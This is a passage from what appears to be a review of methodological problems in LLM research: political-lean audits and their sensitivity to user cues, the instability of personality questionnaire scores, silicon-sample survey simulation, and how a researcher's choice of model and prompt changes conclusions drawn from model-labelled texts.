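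In the first phase, each model answered every question once with no introduction, as in most audits. All six leaned left on all three instruments. Their average PCT answers ranged from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 to 2, and their Typology scores from −0.70 to −0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. They were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of the survey questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

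The second phase repeated the PCT, the Typology items and the 500 most partisan survey questions under six conditions, bringing the total to 30,990 replies. One condition had no introduction, another began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and a third replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The table gives the range across models for the 500 survey questions. Its last column comes from a follow-up on 30 of them, which also prompted the models to predict which answer the asker wanted to hear.

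| Stated asker | Items on which the model was closer to Democrats | Replies saying the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative cue lowered the share of items on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points and put all six models on the Republican side. On the PCT, five of the six crossed to the right of centre. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from −1.26 to +0.73. The exception was GPT-4o, which moved only from −1.12 to −0.50.

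The progressive cue raised the share by just 10 to 17 points. Measured by the distance between the models' answers and each party's, the rightward shift was 0.081 and the leftward shift 0.010, hence the paper's headline claim that accommodation was eight times larger to the right. All six models shifted more to the right than to the left, but the eightfold ratio is fragile because its denominator is close to zero. Another analysis in the paper gives a ratio of about 13, and the leftward shift disappeared when Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs instead of using one.

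Much of the asymmetry in the percentages comes from where the models started. A model that is closer to Democrats on about 74% of items can rise by at most 26 points but fall by as much as 74. As a share of the available distance, the two shifts were nearly equal, at about 58% for the progressive cue and 61% for the conservative cue, using the midpoints of the ranges. Bućan and colleagues make a similar point about earlier audits that disagreed over which way models are easier to steer. When a model starts off centre, the prompt that moves it furthest may not be the one that brings it closest to its target.

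Their own experiment gave seven models 12 political personas in the system message ("You believe..."), plus a baseline with none. The persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on a social one, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The audit of 26 models kept the persona fixed and varied the wording, and the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance. These results are compatible because each figure depends on what the researchers chose to vary. Adding a persona also doesn't count as an equivalent wording of the prompt when the claim is about a model's default leaning.

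A cue about the user is different, because real users do reveal their politics. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, some with openings like "I am a Democrat". All the models were sensitive to such cues to some degree. Their answers also changed over the four months, sometimes abruptly and without an announced update.

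A user can also signal a political position without stating it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) preregistered a test of ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They asked the same questions in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and an average of 4.2% for closed ones. The closed models varied widely. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, and the other two closed models in at most 0.9%. An auditor who writes questions in one side's vocabulary therefore gives the model a political cue, perhaps without noticing.

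### A real default, or an answer for the auditor?

One reading of the April 2026 results is that models have a real left-leaning default, which context can modify. Törnberg and Schimmel favour another, in which the audit partly measures how a model accommodates the person it takes to be asking. An unmarked multiple-choice question looks like research. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of replies, and 91% cited the survey format. If they also expect such people to want left-wing answers, an audit would find a left lean even in a model with no default lean of its own. (Whether models flatter users in general is a separate question, with its own tests.)

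The 75% figure in the table is their most direct evidence, but it has other possible explanations. The models guessed the asker's preferred answer and gave their own in the same reply, so one may have influenced the other. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct would also predict that a researcher wants to hear it. When the models rated the default asker's ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, just below the midpoint of 4. This does not fit well with the idea that they were adjusting their answers to suit a progressive.

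Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right under the conservative cue (r = 0.80). They consider this a sign of accommodation, because a model with a firm ideology should resist the cue. But with only six models, the correlation is weak evidence. It would also appear under almost any explanation, because if the cue moves every model to roughly the same position, those that start further from it must move further.

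The cue is also ambiguous, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could work as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used a less ambiguous cue, a short biography of the user placed before an unchanged survey question. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users still differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. Models therefore do accommodate the user, but this doesn't show that accommodation produces the lean when the prompt contains no information about the user.

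If models lean left to suit an implied researcher, the lean should shrink when the asker is someone whose politics are not obvious. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on 30 questions, with the asker described as a student doing homework, an "ordinary American" or a retiree. The student made no difference. The ordinary American moved the answers right by 0.035 and the retiree by 0.032, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. This favours the view that the lean is a real default, although no asker is certain to be neutral.

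A stronger test would collect the model's guess about the asker and its answer in separate conversations, then look at the questions where the two don't match. If a model predicts that the asker wants the Republican answer and still gives the Democratic one, accommodation can't explain that answer. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models can't distinguish a default lean from a habit of pleasing the user, because instruction tuning could create either. But if models lean left because the survey format suggests that a researcher is asking, removing the format should weaken the lean, and several recent studies have dropped that format.

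### Beyond the questionnaire

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Kimi K3, on plain questions such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" The models answered in free text, without having to choose a side. Each model gave five replies for every combination of 28 topics and six length limits, for a total of 6,720 requests. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared each reply with a list of arguments for and against, and measured which arguments it included, which it kept when space was short, and how many words each received.

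All eight models gave more emphasis to libertarian and left-wing arguments on all three measures. But the list of arguments was slightly unbalanced, and after allowing for that, Grok 4 was marginally to the right on one economic measure. The size of the lean again depended on the method. The social lean was larger than the economic one when measured by which arguments the models kept under a tight word limit (0.30 against 0.18, where zero means equal emphasis), but smaller when measured by the number of words (0.23 against 0.31).

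This is probably the best evidence that the lean isn't just a product of forced choice or the survey format. But it concerns what models emphasize, and a model that gives more space to better-supported arguments could also show a tilt. The economic results come from only nine topics.

Prompts can get closer to ordinary use than this. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 3,916 templates for writing requests with 212 political issues in three framings, all drawn from real conversations, giving 2.49 million prompts from which researchers can sample. A sample should also cover several languages. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote roughly 74,000 political passages in 16 languages. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in what counted as neutral as the choice of model did.

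*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that the left lean in models' opinions did not carry over to their decisions. On Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, 66 models generally agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then gave nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. One model refused almost every time, and the other eight agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes.

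Part of this change may come from the new format. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 98% of the votes, but it may have been recalling some of the outcomes, since the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026. A rerun on referendums held after the models' training ended would rule out recall.

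## Personality questionnaires: are a model's scores stable?

Researchers who test a model's personality usually measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A common questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory (BFI), has 44 short statements, which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight of them concern extraversion. Five of these describe an extravert ("Is talkative"), and their ratings are used unchanged. The other three describe an introvert ("Tends to be quiet") and are reverse-keyed, so the scorer subtracts each rating from 6. The extraversion score is the mean of the eight results.

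To test a model, the researcher puts the statements into a prompt. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented them one at a time in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026). Their prompt, printed in the extended version of the paper (2025), tells the model that it is taking part in a psychological evaluation and must answer with a single digit, guessing if unsure. Other researchers paste in the whole questionnaire at once.

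### One item under four prompts

Suppose a model replies 4 to "Is talkative", meaning that it agrees. The researcher then reverses the scale, so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree". A model that follows the labels will now reply 2. But if the model tends to write 4, it will reply 4 again, and the researcher has to record disagreement. The item's score falls by two points, and the extraversion score, which is the average of eight statements, falls by 0.25. If the model writes 4 for all eight statements, its extraversion score falls from 3.25 to 2.75.

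According to *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), reversing the options or the scale changed the scores of ChatGPT and Llama 2, although studies of people had found no such effect. In *LMLPA* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo's answers to the 44 Big Five Inventory statements before and after a reversal agreed only moderately.

Question order can matter when the model's earlier replies remain in its context. If it has just agreed that it "tends to be quiet", it is probably less likely to agree that it is talkative. Adding a persona is a more drastic change. A model told to be a Buddhist monk might well reply 2, but this prompt isn't an equivalent wording if the claim is about the model's default personality. However, "You are a helpful assistant" is also a persona, and many researchers treat it as the default.

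### PERSIST: 250 orders and 100 paraphrases

For their test framework, PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues collected over two million responses to the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 statements about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They tested 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, according to the abstract. The methods section lists 27, mostly from 2024 and 2025, plus Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the basic experiment, each model answered the statements in 250 random orders, with its earlier answers in view. The temperature was zero, which removes nearly all randomness from word choice, so the variation came from the order.

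The main measure is the standard deviation of a model's rating of one statement across runs. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, it exceeded 0.3 points on the five-point scale. A rating that is 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages eight to ten ratings, so its standard deviation would be about 0.1 if the ratings varied independently and 0.3 if they all moved together. Tosato and colleagues call the variation "substantial instability", which seems fair for single answers but may be too strong for the trait scores of the largest models.

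Scores varied less in larger models. These models also described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic, often beyond the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that these extreme scores could explain some of the added consistency, because a rating already at 5 can only go down.

Reasoning before each answer generally increased the variation. However, the reasoning experiments ran at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models do badly at zero. A model that reasons at that temperature picks many words at random before it reaches the digit, so the extra variation may be sampling noise rather than greater sensitivity to question order.

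Keeping the conversation history made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Without the history, question order can't matter, since the model sees one statement at a time. For the paraphrasing test, Tosato and colleagues had a Qwen model write 100 versions of every statement, and two of the researchers checked the results. Paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering in the four larger models, but there was no significant difference in the others. Testing the larger models only by shuffling the questions would therefore have overestimated their stability.

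As one would expect, the antisocial and schizophrenia personas scored higher on the undesirable traits. According to the abstract, "misaligned personas" also varied more than the helpful assistant. In the appendix, this difference is significant for the schizophrenia persona (p < 0.05) but not for the antisocial persona (p = 0.26), the more natural example of misalignment.

Ratings varied about as much after Tosato and colleagues adapted the questionnaires to language models (p = 0.29). They rewrote statements that assume a human life, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". Some of the new statements also seem to measure something else. For example, "Is generally trusting" became "Tends to accept premises without question", which turns a virtue into a fault. Careful adaptation can make items more relevant to language models, though relevant items can still get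 unstable answers. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) found that adapted items could describe language models adequately, while the original human ones could not.

### Studies that report stable profiles

Several recent papers reach the opposite conclusion. Heston and Gillette (2025), in *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, tested four chatbots from April 2024, starting a new chat for each test. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports a "stable and reproducible" baseline personality from five trials under neutral conditions, then shows that scores change when the prompt mentions a location or an event.

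Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian. They describe the profiles as "relatively stable", with the personality scales steadier than those for anxiety and depression. They used a single prompt, chosen because it produced the fewest refusals and the most usable replies. Choosing it without looking at the scores protects well against prompt-hacking, but we can't know from one prompt what scores another would have produced. They changed only the temperature between runs, with three runs at each of four settings. Two of the settings were 0 and 0.1, where a model gives almost the same reply every time by design.

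In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. They sent each item in a separate request, which rules out order effects. A classifier trained on the other runs identified the model from its answers in one run about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When they tried a second prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, while other models changed more. But they ran the second prompt two months after the first, so updates to the models may explain some of the differences.

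How Shao and colleagues handled non-answers also affects the profile. If a model declined an item, they sent it again, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first valid rating, so a model that declined four times and then wrote 3 was scored as a 3. Even so, 13% of items never got a rating, ranging from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In PERSIST, where models were prompted to guess, invalid replies spoiled at most 0.35% of runs.

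An older study comes closer to a multiverse. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, combined five instructions, five versions of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two scale directions. This gave 2,500 specifications for each of four models. The standard deviations of the trait scores across them were:

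| Model | Lowest of the five traits | Highest of the five traits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Huang and colleagues judged GPT-3.5-Turbo reliable because its scores varied less across prompts than the scores of thousands of people, which had standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9. This standard is lenient, because a model can meet it while varying almost as much as different people do. By the same comparison, changing the prompt altered GPT-4-Turbo's scores about as much as replacing one person with another.

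### Why repeats can't show stability across prompts

Repeating one prompt doesn't measure how much scores vary between prompts. Suppose a model's extraversion score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across repeats and 0.4 across prompts, the latter being roughly the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Five repeats will typically all fall within about a tenth of a point of each other, and the researcher will report excellent reliability. But switching to another prompt will change the score by nearly half a point on average.

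The same applies to the classifier. If a model always answers a particular sentence oddly, that quirk helps to identify it in every run, even if the quirk would disappear under a paraphrase. Shao and colleagues have better evidence from their cross-language test, in which a classifier trained on one language still identified the model up to 78% of the time in the other. Something about each model evidently persists through translation, though it need not be a personality trait.

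### Yes-saying that looks like a trait

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, suggest what else it could be. They separate a respondent's trait from response bias, a habit of choosing one end of the scale whatever the statement says. On a scale with midpoint m, a rating is

m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where θ is the trait, b is the bias, and k is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. If F is the mean rating of the ordinary items and R that of the reverse-keyed items, then

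θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model gives an average of 4 to statements like "I worry about things" and 3.6 to statements like "I keep my cool". Its neuroticism is 3.2, close to the midpoint, and its bias is 0.8. The same model would look anxious on a questionnaire with only the worry items, where it would score 4, and serene on one with only the calm items, where it would score 2.4.

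Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the ordinary items tended to agree less with the reverse-keyed ones (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82). Across models, the correlations were positive (0.61 to 0.81), so models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also agreed more with "I keep my cool". They calculated that response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. The bias was also stable within each model, so biased scores would pass a test of repeatability and could help a classifier recognise the model.

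These percentages need some care because about half of the open models had fewer than 7.5 billion parameters, and five models gave the same number to every statement. Without those five, the share is still 78% to 87%. The ten proprietary models were less biased, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus still had noticeably different profiles on ordinary and reversed items. A questionnaire with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items also cancels the bias out of the final score. A quarter of the bias remains on the BFI's extraversion scale, which has five ordinary items and three reversed, and all of it remains on a scale with no reversed items.

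### Rankings, absolute scores, or neither?

Absolute scores are not stable. They varied across Huang and colleagues' 2,500 specifications, and two of the studies that found stable profiles disagree about what the profile is. *PTCBENCH* reports consistently low neuroticism across models, while Fedorinina and colleagues name neuroticism as a dominant tendency in almost all the models they tested. The two studies used different models, languages and questionnaires, so both results may be accurate for their own set-up, but neither can be generalized to all language models.

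Rankings of models are not much more stable. In Huang and colleagues' results, the widest gap between two models was 0.88 points, between Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4-Turbo on neuroticism. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and each model gets its own randomly chosen specification, the order of these two reverses about one time in six. For agreeableness, where the widest gap was 0.23 points, it reverses about two times in five. Giving both models the same specification would reduce reversals if it moves their scores in the same direction. Zierahn and colleagues, who tested 244 models, found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also so closely correlated (0.92 or more) that they were hardly distinct. Shao and colleagues found significant differences between models on 19 of 20 dimensions, but used only one prompt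 for this comparison.

The weaker claim that chat models tend to describe themselves as agreeable and conscientious holds up better. In all four of Huang and colleagues' models, the mean for both traits was at least 1.6 standard deviations above the midpoint, so roughly 95% or more of specifications should give scores above the midpoint. Training probably explains this, because Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than the base models they came from. Response bias can't explain it, since nearly half of the items for these traits are reverse-keyed. The pattern may not extend to small models, as most of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models scored near the midpoint on every trait.

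A more stable measure might make some of the rankings reliable. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) computed trait scores from the internal activations of three small models, and these scores varied less across ten sets of prompts than questionnaire scores did. But stability alone would not make the scores useful. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), most models kept nearly the same Big Five profile when the researchers varied the generation settings or the persona, but the profiles did not predict how the models behaved.

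## Simulated survey respondents and text annotation

Researchers also use language models to study people and texts. Some have a model answer surveys in place of people, and others have it label texts, for instance by marking which sentences in a party's manifesto are economically right-wing. The resulting claims are about voters or manifestos, not the model's own disposition. But the researcher must still choose a model and a prompt, and the largest counts of how often that choice changes a conclusion come from these two uses.

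### The exaggerated partisan gap

A researcher simulates a survey respondent by describing a person in the prompt, such as a 45-year-old White man who is a strong Republican, and then asking the model a survey question. Doing this for hundreds of described people produces a "silicon sample". The persona is part of the method here, although adding one to a study of a model's own politics would change what the study was claiming.

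Crainic and colleagues tested whether the gap between simulated Democrats and simulated Republicans would keep its direction when they varied the model, persona, question framing, system message register, temperature and number of worked examples in the prompt. Their multiverse had 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications, and covered three items from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters.

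The expected gap appeared in 95% of specifications on two of the items and 83% on the third. A shuffling test put the threshold for chance at about 49%, and all three results are far above it. The direction of the gap holds up well on the first two items. On the third, about one specification in six failed to show the gap, so a researcher who ran only one specification could easily have missed it.

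The simulated sample overstated how far apart Democrats and Republicans are. On the items that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap in the ANES. If real Democrats and Republicans differed by 30 points on a question, the simulated ones would differ by about 51 to 65.

The choice that explained the most variance depended on the topic. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16% of the variance and the model for 6.5%, but on the other two items the model accounted for the most. A plausible reason is that a question about guns can stress public safety or individual rights, and a model playing a Republican may answer those two versions differently. If the framings of the other items differed less in substance, differences between models would account for a larger share. The shares can't confirm this explanation, because framing could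 also have the larger share on gun control if the six models happened to agree about guns. If the framings did raise different considerations, some of them were arguably different questions.

Current models exaggerate too. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-6.1-Sol on up to three US surveys. The simulated party gap was 1.39 to 2.23 times the human one, whereas two samples of real people gave ratios of 0.98 to 1.09. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people. GPT-6.1-Sol had the worst figure on every measure. However, it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, while the two open models gave a separate answer distribution for each item. Seeing all the questions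 together may have made its answers follow party lines more closely, so the comparison doesn't show that stronger models are worse.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar flattening outside the United States. Each of its 14,000 synthetic respondents had the attributes of a real participant in the European Social Survey. The real participants' answers to 15 attitude questions varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, while the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini varied along about five.

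Bang and colleagues tried to reduce the excess correlations by adding life stories to the prompt, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and raising the temperature. All three changes weakened the correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. When Qwen's personas were asked the same questions twice, the consistency of their answers fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. The improvement disappeared when the personas were forced to answer consistently.

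### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

A silicon sample can resemble the real one in some respects and not in others. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, using 252 configurations for each person. One scale measured belief in a just world, the view that people generally get what they deserve. The other measured the difference between a person's gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans.

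Each configuration combined one of nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini, with one of several settings for temperature or reasoning effort, an amount of demographic information (none, age and gender, or extensive), and a way of presenting the items (all at once, one scale at a time, or one item at a time). Cummins scored each configuration on whether it ranked the 85 people correctly, matched the distribution of their scores, and recovered the correlation between the two scales.

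| Criterion | Ideal or human figure | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, just world | 1 | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking, gut feelings | 1 | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from human distribution, just world | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Distance from human distribution, gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Correlation between the scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

The human distances come from comparing random halves of the 85 people, and the ranges for distance cover the middle 95% of configurations.

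No configuration did well on every criterion, since all of them ranked people poorly. A configuration's score on one criterion also did little to predict its scores on the others. Of the ten correlations among the five scores, two were significant in the hoped-for direction, two were significant in the opposite direction, and six were not significant. For example, configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to be further off on the correlation between the scales. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a similar conflict in its full title, which adds that such changes can worsen the fit to the overall distribution.

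Small changes in configuration had erratic effects. The configuration closest to the human correlation of 0.26 was GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1, with extensive demographics and one item at a time, which gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Some of this variation is probably noise, because a correlation based on 85 cases has a standard error of about 0.11. But random word choice can't explain the whole spread, because the 31 usable configurations at a temperature of zero still ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

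The human correlation is also noisy. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people in half, the two halves' correlations differed by a median of 0.24. The simulated samples missed by a similar amount, 0.26, but a close match doesn't show that a simulation captures how people's scores are related. The most successful configuration was GPT-5-nano with no demographic information and a separate request for each scale. In 89% of splits, it came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did. Nothing linked a simulated person's two scores in that configuration, so any correlation between them must be due to chance. It did well because a fixed number that happens to be near the right answer will usually be closer than an estimate from 42 people.

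Cummins then reran part of a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues that helped make silicon samples popular. They had given GPT-3 most of a real respondent's answers to the 2016 ANES and had it predict the missing one. They compared the strength of association between each pair of variables in the real and simulated data, and the two sets of associations correlated at 0.72.

Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents. Thirteen couldn't produce a full set of associations, sometimes because the model refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. The other 53 gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The 0.84 came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, with a prompt written as a short profile of the person. Its correlation was higher than the original's, but so was its average error in the strength of the associations (0.09 against 0.05). In the first study,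 the same model, temperature and full demographics had been among the worse choices for recovering the correlation between the two scales. A researcher who picked a configuration because it had worked in someone else's paper could easily have picked a bad one.

### How accurate labels can mislead

Researchers usually annotate texts to compare groups of them, and fairly accurate labels can still give a wrong comparison. Annotation does seem safer than simulating survey respondents, because the model only has to read the text it is given. In Çelebi and Penczynski's *Much Ado about Prompting* (2026), models that received the codebooks written for human annotators agreed with those annotators on 82% to 88% of messages from economics experiments.

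Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences from Conservative manifestos and 1,000 from Labour ones, and exactly half of each are economically right-wing. A model labels 90% of the sentences correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to party, the two parties will still look about the same. But suppose the model recognises the parties' styles, and mislabels 100 left-wing Conservative sentences as right-wing and 100 right-wing Labour sentences as left-wing. The researcher will then count 60% of Conservative sentences as right-wing, but only 40% of Labour ones. The labels are still 90% accurate, but the model's mistakes have produced the whole 20-point difference, which is highly statistically significant.

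Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets with human labels, and formed 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. Some groups came from the original data, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and others were based on whether a text contained a certain word. They labelled the texts with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels, then compared the conclusions.

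The table shows some of the models, all from 2024 and 2025. A false positive is a significant difference that was absent from the human labels. The overall rate is the average of the false positive rate for hypotheses without a difference and the rate of missed or reversed differences for hypotheses with one.

| Model | Wrong conclusions | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
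|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.8% | 26.9% | 32.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.1% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.6% | 30.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The smallest Llama model was barely better than labelling at random. Every model produced at least three times as many false positives as random labels did. Random mistakes shrink differences between groups and seldom create them, so the models' mistakes must often have been correlated with the groups being compared, like the party-linked mistakes in the manifesto example.

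Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. For the differences that GPT-4o correctly detected, only 2.7% of its estimates were within 10% of the size found with human labels.

High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 93%, half of the conclusions were wrong. Agreement among the human annotators didn't predict the error rate either. Of the 85 papers in Baumann and colleagues' literature review that recommended language models for annotation, 48 did not address model validation.

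### Producing a chosen result

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from how a researcher configured the model, whether accidental or deliberate. They also calculated how often a dishonest researcher could find a configuration that gives a wrong conclusion. With 18 models and at least five prompts, a researcher has 90 to 126 configurations to choose from for each hypothesis. At least one configuration gave a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference. For hypotheses with a real difference, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

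A suspicious reviewer might object to the weaker models. Restricting the researcher to the seven best, and so to 35 to 49 configurations, helps, but the researcher could still produce a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide a real difference for 68.1%. However, a result obtained this way may not hold on the next model. In a test by Thomas and colleagues, six of seven configurations that had produced a chosen result on one model failed to do so on the next.

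Baumann and colleagues report that prompt engineering accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in whether a conclusion is wrong, in a regression that explained only 15% of the total variance. The analysis recorded only whether a prompt included examples and whether it was brief or detailed, so it didn't measure the effect of a particular paraphrase. The finding means that no general style of prompt is reliably safer, which is compatible with individual prompts giving opposite conclusions.

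In *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card admires the study but doubts parts of the error rates. Human annotators make mistakes too, so the model may sometimes have been right and the "ground truth" wrong. Card also thinks many of the hypotheses are artificial. If a researcher compares texts that contain "economy" with texts that don't, the word itself may affect the model's label. Almost any two groups of real texts also differ slightly, so some of the false positives could be small true differences that went undetected in the human labels. Splitting the texts at random would avoid this problem. Baumann and colleagues included such splits, but Card regrets that they made little use of them.

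These are good reasons not to take 31% as the chance that a typical published finding is wrong. A researcher with a strong, well-motivated hypothesis probably faces a lower risk. However, Baumann and colleagues report that the rates stay largely stable after allowing for uncertainty in the human results. The criticisms also have little bearing on the figures for deliberate manipulation. If two prompts give opposite conclusions about the same texts, at least one conclusion is wrong, even if the human labels are wrong too.

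### What a human-labelled sample corrects

A researcher who labels a random sample of the texts by hand can measure the model's mistakes and subtract them. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, recommend this for any estimate that relies on a model's labels. In their examples from finance and politics, changing the model or prompt changed the size, sign and significance of the results, and without human labels there was no way to tell which result to believe. In its simplest form, the correction is

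corrected share = model's share in all texts + (human share − model's share in the sample).

Suppose the researcher with the manifestos hand-labels 100 sentences from each party. In the Conservative sample, about 50% of the human labels should be right-wing, compared with 60% of the model's, so the corrected share is 60 + (50 − 60), or 50%. The corrected share for Labour is 40 + (50 − 40), also 50%, so the false difference between the parties disappears. If another prompt had put the Conservatives at 70%, the sample would have shown an excess of about 20 points, and the correction would have subtracted it. The choice of prompt still affects the precision of the result but no longer biases it.

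The model's labels still make the estimates more precise. With 100 human labels alone, the standard error of each party's share is 5 points. With the correction it is about 3 points, because the model labels 90% of sentences correctly and only its mistakes add uncertainty. Ludwig and colleagues likewise find that corrected estimates are often more precise than estimates from human labels alone.

Baumann and colleagues report less encouraging results. Using 100 human labels and no model gave false positives about 10% of the time. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised this to at least 30%. Two published correction methods lowered the false positive rate, one of them to the intended 5%, but the rate of missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected labels. On average, researchers with 1,000 human labels did best by using those labels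 alone, and they still reached a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. Card finds the poor performance of the corrections surprising and suspects that a few cases distort the average.

Part of the explanation may be that a correction helps only if the model is accurate enough. Consider a label that applies to half of the texts, and a model whose mistakes go equally in both directions. The simple correction then beats human labels alone only if the model is wrong on fewer than 25% of texts. For a label that applies to a tenth of the texts, the limit is about 9%. Baumann and colleagues turned tasks with as many as 48 categories into yes-or-no comparisons, so many of their labels must have been rare. (One of the methods they tested can give less weight to a poor model, which should limit the damage.)

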